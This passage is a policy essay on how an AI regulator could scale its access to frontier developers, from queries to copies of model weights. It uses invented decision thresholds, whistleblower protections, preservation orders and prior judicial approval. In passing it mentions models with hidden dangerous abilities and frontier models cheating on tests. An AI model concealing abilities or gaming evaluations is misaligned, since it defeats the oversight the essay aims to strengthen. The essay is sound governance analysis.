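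Destroying records is different, because no safeguard can bring them back. In US federal courts, if a company loses electronic evidence that it should have kept, a judge can tell the jury to presume that the evidence was unfavorable, but only after finding that the company meant to deprive the other side of it. An AI authority could adopt the same rule and treat a deletion as grounds for suspicion about what the files contained only if it was deliberate. An accidental deletion would still justify a search for backups.

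### Reports from staff and the three dismissed researchers

Employees may see a danger long before outsiders do, and they can tell an authority where to look. If an employee reports that "managers ignored an alert on June 27", the authority can limit its demand to that day's records and a handful of people. A warning that AI in general is becoming dangerous may be correct, but it gives no reason to open a particular developer's files. California's complaint quotes current and former OpenAI employees who fear a catastrophic loss of control "in the very near term". Their fear is a reason to take the subject seriously, but it is only weak evidence about any one model.

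An employee's report can be wrong or incomplete. The more a developer divides up its secrets for security, the less each employee can see. An authority should therefore ask whether the employee saw what they describe firsthand and whether any document supports it. A personal grudge is a reason to check the report more carefully, but it doesn't make the report false.

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the researchers said they feared that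 communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

Both accounts could be partly true. Someone whose job is to talk to an outside evaluator can still share something the rules forbid, and a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against people who cause it trouble. The public evidence isn't enough to decide between the two accounts. An authority could compare what the researchers sent METR with the written policy, and check how OpenAI had treated other employees who broke it. It should also interview the three without OpenAI present.

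OpenAI employees who saw three colleagues lose their jobs may hesitate to report a problem, whatever the real reason for the firings. Their silence is therefore less reassuring, though the dismissals are not evidence that any model is dangerous.

California's SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or one of their managers about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the report but doesn't have to prove it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

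The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An employee who reported something like the June 27 alert might not have been able to show that it met this threshold. The law also doesn't list private evaluators such as METR among the people whom employees may tell, so someone in Korbak's position might have to rely on other protections.

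The European Commission has launched a tool that lets tech workers report illegal conduct confidentially, according to McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*. Since August 2026, EU whistleblower law has also covered breaches of the AI Act. An employer that punishes someone who made a protected report has to prove that it had a different, legitimate reason. An OpenAI researcher in San Francisco could use the reporting tool, but would probably struggle to enforce that protection against an American employer. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in 2025, but Congress does not appear to have passed it.

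## How strong must the evidence be for each level of access?

Deeper access requires stronger evidence, but how much stronger depends on how much more examiners would find with it. If examiners on site would find almost everything they could find with a copy of the weights, even strong suspicion doesn't justify taking the copy. A short calculation makes this comparison explicit. Its numbers are invented, so it can't settle a real case, but it shows which guesses affect the decision and how wrong a guess can be before the decision changes.

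### A rule for moving to a deeper level

Suppose there is a probability *p* that a model has a serious hidden danger, and a chance *d* that examiners with a given level of access would find it. Finding the danger avoids a loss *L*. The access itself has a cost *c*, which includes staff time, disruption and the expected loss from leaks. The expected gain from the examination is

*p* × *d* × *L* − *c*

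Moving from level *j* to a deeper level *k* is worthwhile if level *k* has the larger expected gain, which means

*p* > (*c*ₖ − *c*ⱼ) / ((*d*ₖ − *d*ⱼ) × *L*)

The fraction divides the extra cost of the deeper level of access by the extra loss that level would avoid if the danger were certain to exist.

*Multistage Adjudication* (Kaplow 2013) analyzes the similar decision of whether a court or agency should let a case continue to its next stage. Continuing is worthwhile only if the gain from deterring harmful acts exceeds the costs of continuing plus the loss from discouraging harmless acts. The rule above leaves out both effects on behavior. A developer that expects examiners may be less tempted to hide a danger, which is a reason to lower the thresholds. But developers may also look for fewer incidents if reporting them candidly brings examiners in, and that is a reason to raise the thresholds.

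Kaplow also describes a catch-22 in lawsuits, in which plaintiffs must have incriminating information before they can see the files that contain it. An authority avoids this problem because the rule requires only a probability, which can be quite low.

### An illustrative example

Let *L* be 1,000. If one unit is a million dollars, that is $1 billion, the amount of damage California's SB 53 uses in defining a catastrophic risk. The table gives invented values for four levels of access. Each threshold is the probability above which moving up from the previous row is worthwhile.

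| Level of access | Chance of finding the danger (*d*) | Cost (*c*) | Threshold for *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examination | 0 | 0 | – |
| Queries | 0.30 | 1 | 0.33% |
| Secure enclave | 0.60 | 10 | 3% |
| On-site review | 0.80 | 40 | 15% |
| Copy of the weights | 0.82 | 140 | Never |

An enclave costs 9 more than queries and adds 0.30 to the chance of finding the danger, so its threshold is 9 / (0.30 × 1,000), or 3%. A copy costs 100 more than an on-site review and adds only 0.02, so its threshold is 100 / (0.02 × 1,000), or 500%, which no probability can reach.

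An official who wants a copy of the weights should have to explain why the next best method isn't enough. If an authority compares the copy only with doing nothing, the copy becomes worthwhile when *p* is about 17%, and the authority could choose the wrong method. At 20%, for example, the copy has an expected gain of 24, compared with 120 for an on-site review.

Auditors' fees are the smaller part of the costs in the table. *Frontier AI Auditing* loosely estimates that an audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 at its lowest level of assurance and could cost several million dollars a year at either of its top two levels. Most of the 40 units for an on-site review must therefore be expected leaks and disruption. If good security cut the total to 20 units, the threshold for going on site would fall from 15% to 5%.

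### How evidence changes the probability

Suppose the authority starts with a 1% probability that a model is dangerous, then receives evidence that is five times as likely to come from a dangerous model as from a safe one. For example, half of dangerous models and a tenth of safe ones might produce it. Out of 1,000 models, 10 would be dangerous and 5 of those would produce the evidence, as would 99 of the 990 safe ones. The probability that a model with this evidence is dangerous is then 5 out of 104, or about 4.8%. Evidence twenty times as likely to come from a dangerous model would raise the probability from 1% to about 17%.

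| Expected gain | *p* = 1% | *p* = 4.8% | *p* = 17% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | 2 | 13 | 49 |
| Secure enclave | −4 | 19 | 91 |
| On-site review | −32 | −2 | 94 |
| Copy of the weights | −132 | −101 | −2 |

With no special evidence, the authority should only send queries. The weaker evidence justifies an enclave, and the stronger evidence justifies an on-site review. But 17% is close to the threshold between the two, so the review is only slightly better there and an authority that chose the enclave would lose little.

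*Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules* (Kaplow, 2013) shows that many legal rules can be put in this form, in which an outcome follows once the evidence is strong enough. An authority that starts from a 1% probability that the danger is real needs evidence about 3 times likelier if the danger is real than if it is not to require an enclave, and about 17.5 times likelier to require an on-site review. Starting from 0.1%, the figures are about 31 and 176. An authority that starts from 5% needs no further evidence to require an enclave.

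The starting probability therefore matters as much as the evidence, and people tend to neglect it. *Why Courts Should Not Quantify Probable Cause* (Kerr, 2011) recounts a puzzle by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In a city where 15% of cabs are blue, a witness who identifies cab colors correctly 80% of the time says a blue cab caused an accident. The chance that the cab was blue is about 41%, but many people put it at 80%.

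Nobody knows how many frontier models have serious hidden dangers, so the 1% is a guess. Routine inspections of developers that nobody suspects would be the best way to learn how common such dangers are.

### What happens if the assumptions are wrong

If the loss is ten times smaller, every threshold is ten times higher. Queries then require a probability of 3.3%, an enclave requires 30%, and an on-site review is never worthwhile. A probability of 4.8% or 17% would justify only queries. An authority should therefore name the danger it suspects before choosing a level, because *L* is much larger for a hidden ability to help build a biological weapon than for a habit of flattering users.

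Evidence can also look stronger than it is when two reports have the same source. Suppose two employees each say that managers hid a failed test, and each report is five times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. If both employees saw the results independently, the two reports together are 25 times as likely if the danger is real. They raise the probability of danger from 1% to about 20%, which is enough for an on-site review. If the second employee only heard the story from the first, the probability stays at the 4.8% justified by the first report alone, and the authority should use an enclave.

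False positives add another cost. Let *f* be the chance that examiners wrongly report a danger in a safe model, and *F* the cost of acting on that mistake. The rule becomes

*p* > (extra *c* + extra *f* × *F*) / (extra *d* × *L* + extra *f* × *F*)

Suppose an enclave test wrongly flags 5% more safe models than queries do, and each mistake costs 200 because it delays a harmless product. The enclave's threshold then roughly doubles, from 3% to 6%, so the weaker evidence no longer justifies an enclave test. Deeper access can also correct mistakes. Charnock and colleagues expect evaluators with more time and context to overstate dangers less often, because they can repeat tests. If an on-site review cut false alarms from the enclave's 5% to 1%, the threshold for on-site review would fall from 15% to about 11%.

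Officials can often decide without a good estimate of *p*. Any value between 3% and 15% leads to the enclave, so two advisers who believe 4% and 14% don't need to resolve their disagreement. If their estimates are on opposite sides of a threshold, the authority should look for a cheap test that could show which adviser is right. *Optimal Multistage Adjudication* treats the decision to continue a legal case similarly, as a question of what further information is worth.

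Extreme losses are harder to handle because an official could justify almost any demand by imagining a large enough disaster. If *L* is a million instead of a thousand, the threshold falls to 0.015% for an on-site review and to only 0.5% even for a copy of the weights.

If a model is dangerous enough to cause a loss of a million, a thief who steals a copy could cause a similar loss. An estimate that raises the loss from missing the danger should therefore raise the loss from a leak too. The copy avoids a further expected loss of *p* × 0.02 × *L* by finding more dangers, but if it raises the chance of theft by *s*, it also adds an expected loss of *p* × *s* × *L*. Both *p* and *L* cancel, so the copy can be worthwhile only if *s* is less than 2%, however large *L* is. This argument is strongest for an ability that a thief could use, and weaker if the danger lies in how the developer itself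 uses the model.

The low threshold of 0.015% may be right for an on-site review. If losses could be that large, almost every frontier developer would exceed it, and the rule would in effect support routine inspections.

### Do such numbers feign precision?

*Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016) describes a robbery case in Washington, D.C., that depended on one eyewitness, who rated her certainty as "seven or eight" out of ten. In 2004, an appeals court reversed the guilty finding, partly because judges in surveys had set the threshold for proof beyond a reasonable doubt higher than that. A dissenting judge called the attempt to put a number on the standard "a search for fool's gold".

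The objection is stronger for frontier AI because it has no record of past cases from which to estimate *p* or *L*. Officials who already want the weights could also choose an *L* that justifies access.

Kerr objects that numbers make people overlook information they haven't been given. Suppose police want to search a Harvard dorm room, and their only evidence is a reliable study that found marijuana in 60% of such rooms. They don't mention that an undercover investigation linked half of the rooms to drugs but found nothing on this one. If all the linked rooms had marijuana, the chance of finding it in this room would be only 20%, not 60%. The police also have a cheap, accurate marijuana detector and chose not to use it on this room. Kerr argues that a judge who relies on intuition will sense that something is missing, while a judge who sees "60%" may not.

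An AI authority could likewise cite a high rate of cheating among frontier models and leave out its own tests that found no cheating in the model under review. The best remedy is to require the authority to list the tests that found nothing and the obvious tests it didn't run, and to explain why it didn't run them. That would improve the decision whether or not anyone quantified the evidence.

A defender of the rule can also reply that the levels may stay in the same order even if the threshold values change. If every cost in the example doubled, the thresholds would be 0.67%, 6% and 30%, still in the same order. The case against a copy is particularly robust, because at 17% an on-site review would still be better even if the extra cost of 100 were an overestimate by a factor of nearly 30.

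The order can change, however. If an enclave had a 40% chance of finding the danger instead of 60%, the authority should never choose it and should go straight from queries to an on-site review at about 8%. The values of *d* therefore deserve the most scrutiny, and they depend on what the authority is looking for.

The rule is more useful in an authority's guidance than in a statute. The authority could publish ranges for *L* and *c* for each type of danger before any case arises, so officials can't adjust them to fit a particular developer. The statute could describe the required evidence in words.

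### How legal standards compare

Most legal standards don't include numbers, but *Legal Standards By The Numbers* reports a survey in which 124 US judges supplied them. The spread in the table is the standard deviation, in percentage points.

| Standard | Typical use | Average answer | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | A brief police stop | 42% | 22.5 |
| Probable cause | A search or arrest | 50% | 16.6 |
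| Preponderance of the evidence | Most civil cases | 54% | 5.4 |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Ending parental rights | 73% | 10.6 |
| Beyond a reasonable doubt | A criminal conviction | 90% | 7.0 |

Even the lowest average is nearly three times the example's 15% threshold for an on-site review. If *p* were 40% and the law required probable cause for any deep access, the authority could only send queries, for a gain of 119, although an on-site review would bring a gain of 280.

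The judges are being reasonable, because most crimes do much less damage than the billion dollars in the example, and the enclave's threshold was already 30% for a loss of $100 million. A police search of a home also violates someone's privacy, which many people would say can't be measured in money. Privacy is a weaker reason to protect a company's training records, though it matters more for private messages among its staff.

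The judges also disagreed most about the standards they would use to approve a search. In an earlier survey that Kerr cites, 166 federal judges put probable cause anywhere from 10% to 90%. An AI law that required only "reasonable suspicion" would mean different things in different courtrooms. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by adding examples of evidence that is or isn't enough. Crespo's *Probable Cause Pluralism* describes the certainty required for a search as a starting point with adjustments, closer to a sliding threshold than a fixed number.

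Under the precautionary principle that governments adopted at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective action against serious or irreversible environmental harm. The decision rule is consistent with this, since it can justify action at 3%. A stronger version of the principle would require a developer to prove its model safe. Precaution is also a reason against copying the weights, however, because a leaked model is itself a serious and irreversible harm. Even the stronger version therefore does not clearly support taking the weights on any suspicion. In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), the EU's General Court (then called the Court of First Instance) accepted precautionary measures before there was full proof of a risk, but not measures based on a purely hypothetical one.

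### When to skip a level

An authority would normally try the milder levels first. A clean result lowers the probability but may not be a reason to stop. If *p* is 17% and an enclave test finds nothing, *p* falls to about 7.5%. An on-site review would find half of the dangers that the enclave test missed, so its threshold is 30 / (0.5 × 1,000), or 6%. Because *p* is still above that threshold, the authority should go on to the review.

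Trying the enclave first also saves only about 3 units on average, assuming the examiners can reuse the enclave's work on site. At 17%, the enclave has about a 10% chance of finding the danger, which would make the on-site review unnecessary and save 30 units.

The expected loss from a delay can easily exceed that. The on-site review would find dangers that the enclave test would miss, with an expected loss of about 34 units (0.17 × 0.2 × 1,000). If the chance of the harm happening during the enclave test is more than about 9%, the authority should go on site immediately.

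The same figure applies to the risk that the developer will destroy evidence. A developer that is asked for an enclave test learns that it is under suspicion. If there is more than a 9% chance that it will respond by deleting what only an on-site review would find, the authority shouldn't warn it by requesting the test. The authority needs specific grounds for believing this, such as earlier deletions or an instruction to staff to clear their files, because otherwise it could claim a risk of deletion in every case.

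Some questions also can't be answered with a lower level of access. For example, queries and enclaves reveal almost nothing about whether managers hid a failed test. If neither has any chance of uncovering this and an on-site review has a 60% chance, the review should come first, with a threshold of 40 / (0.6 × 1,000), or about 7%.

An authority that skips a level should explain why in writing within a few days. If a reviewer then finds the reasons inadequate, the authority should have to delete what it collected and start again at the lower level.

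### Why preservation orders should come first

A preservation order requires a developer to keep its records and models in case an authority needs to examine them later. The order alone doesn't give anyone access to them.

In January 2026, the European Commission ordered X to keep all internal documents and data about its chatbot Grok until the end of the year, after Grok had produced sexual images of women and children. The order extended one from 2025 about X's algorithms and illegal content, according to Deccan Chronicle's *EU Commission Has Ordered X To Retain All Grok Documents*. A spokesperson said the Commission wanted the documents kept "because we have doubts about your compliance", and that it had not opened a new formal investigation. The Brussels Times' *European Commission orders X to retain all documents relating to Grok* called the order a preventive measure. The Commission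 opened a formal investigation on January 26, according to its *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026).

That order came under the Digital Services Act. The European Commission's regulation on evaluating AI models doesn't mention similar orders. The Commission might be able to order preservation as an interim measure, but it would then need more evidence to make a developer keep a model than to demand access to it, when it should need less.

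In the example, even slight suspicion justifies such an order. Suppose that without the order, a dishonest developer's deletions would cut an on-site review's chance of success from 0.8 to 0.5, and that the authority has a one in five chance of later wanting a review. If *p* is 1%, the order is worth 0.01 × 0.3 × 1,000 × 0.2 = 0.6 units, or $600,000. Storing 100 saved versions of a model, at 2 terabytes each and $20 per terabyte per month, costs $48,000 a year. If *p* were only 0.1%, the order would be worth $60,000, which is still more than a year of storage.

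Besides requiring storage, an order to preserve data can intrude on users' privacy. In the New York Times case, a judge ordered OpenAI in May 2025 to keep ChatGPT conversations, including ones users had deleted, and OpenAI objected that this violated its users' privacy. The obligation to keep new conversations ended that September. An AI authority should therefore exclude customers' conversations from its preservation orders unless they are relevant to the suspected danger. An order may also force a developer to keep a dangerous model that it would rather destroy. The developer should encrypt that model and give the authority its hash.

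### A possible scheme of triggers and safeguards

The scheme below turns the rule into requirements that a law could state in words. The time limits are suggestions, and other combinations could work.

| Level | Trigger | Who authorizes it | Scope limit | Retention rule | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preservation order | A specific reason for doubt, in writing | A senior official | Named models and records, which nobody opens yet | The developer keeps them for 90 days, renewable | The panel can narrow the order, but the developer must comply meanwhile |
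| Queries | None for routine tests | A senior official | Listed dangers | The authority deletes transcripts after a year unless a case is open | Written objection, answered within a week |
| Enclave or structured interface | One credible piece of evidence about this model or developer | The head of the authority | Agreed analyses and outputs | The authority keeps only the results and the signed record | An independent panel, before the analysis runs |
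| On-site review | Two independent pieces of credible evidence, or a single much stronger one | The independent panel | Named questions, teams and dates | Notes stay in a secure room, and the authority destroys them when the case ends | A court, while the records stay sealed |
| Copy of the weights | Strong evidence of a severe danger, and proof that no other method would work | A judge, after hearing both sides | One version, named tests, isolated machines | Witnessed destruction on a fixed date | A higher court, before any transfer |

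The triggers for the enclave and the on-site review come from the updating example. In that example, one piece of evidence that was five times more likely if the danger is real than if it isn't was enough for an enclave, and two independent pieces of evidence that strong were enough for an on-site review.

The table allows for a copy because an on-site review may not always be possible. If the developer could tamper with its own machines, an on-site review might have only a 50% chance of finding the danger. An enclave at a neutral site would then cost less and have a higher chance, 60%. The copy would therefore have to be compared with the enclave, which puts its threshold at 130 / (0.22 × 1,000), or about 59%. In this case, "strong evidence" should mean that the danger is more likely than not.

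Examiners should also state in advance which results would count as a danger and when they will stop testing. Martino Lena (2026) points out in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* that developers now make these choices themselves and don't have to disclose them. If an authority makes them only after seeing the results, a developer can reasonably suspect that it adjusted its criteria to fit those results.

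Under the Commission's regulation, a developer's lawyers can use documents from the Commission's file only in that case and related ones. The authority should face a similar limit, so that officials looking for a hidden hacking ability can't also search for tax problems. If they come across a second serious danger, they should be able to preserve the evidence and ask the panel to extend the scope.

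Some rival schemes, like that of Charnock and colleagues, base access levels on capability. They are simpler and don't require accusing anyone, but a smaller developer that lied about its tests could still get only the lightest examination. *Frontier AI Auditing* bases its scheme on how sure people need to be of an audit's conclusions. It recommends access in proportion to the risks that people believe a company's systems pose, quick independent mediation of disputes, and negative conclusions about companies that refuse access without good reason. Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside frontier developers, according to Martino Lena. That would make suspicion unnecessary for much of the access in the table.

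These approaches can work together, with capability setting the routine access and suspicion setting how much further an authority may go.

### Should a court or panel approve access first?

Officials who investigate a developer may become too sure of their own theory, so someone independent should approve access beforehand. In 1948, Justice Robert Jackson of the US Supreme Court wrote that a "neutral and detached magistrate" should judge the evidence for a search, instead of an officer in the "competitive enterprise of ferreting out crime". Prior approval also makes officials write down their reasons before they know what they will find, and makes it harder for a government to use an inspection as retaliation. Approval matters most when officials want a copy of the weights, because nobody can take the copy back.

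In practice, judicial approval of warrants can become a formality. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (De Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) examines more than 33,000 warrant applications in Utah. Judges eventually approved 98% of them, and more than 93% on first submission. The median review took three minutes, and judges opened, read and approved one in ten applications within a minute. A 1985 study that observed 84 warrant proceedings found a median of two minutes and twelve seconds, so fast reviews predate electronic applications.

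Police may apply only when they expect to succeed, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that review is useless. The reading times are stronger evidence of poor review. After accounting for the length and complexity of the applications, de Figueiredo and colleagues concluded that judges had probably not read many of the approved warrants carefully or in full. In a random sample, they also found cases in which review had clearly failed.

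An AI panel would have some advantages over those judges. It might see ten applications a year instead of thousands, so it could spend days on each. It could also hear from the developer, who can point out a missing test or suggest an enclave, whereas police usually apply for a warrant without the suspect's knowledge. When warning the developer would endanger the evidence, the panel could appoint a security-cleared expert to argue against the authority.

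Panels are hard to staff because people who understand frontier models often have ties to a developer, while judges are more independent but may not be able to tell a good technical argument from a bad one. A panel could combine a judge with technical members who have no recent contracts with AI companies. It should publish how many applications it approved, narrowed and refused, because approving nearly all of them unchanged would suggest that it isn't scrutinizing them closely.

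Review also takes time and money, so it makes more sense for some levels of access than for others. Suppose each review costs 1 unit and one review in 20 stops an unjustified demand. An unjustified demand for a copy of the weights wastes an extra 100 units, so reviewing these demands saves 5 units on average. Review saves 1.5 units for on-site access, slightly more than it costs, and less than half a unit for an enclave. On these numbers, an authority should need approval to take a copy and probably to go on site, while an enclave test needs only a quick way to object.

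In an emergency, the authority could enter first and apply to a judge within 72 hours. It could seal the models and records, and examine only what it needs to stop the immediate danger. It shouldn't remove the weights under this exception, because once it has secured the machines, it can wait for the judge's decision.
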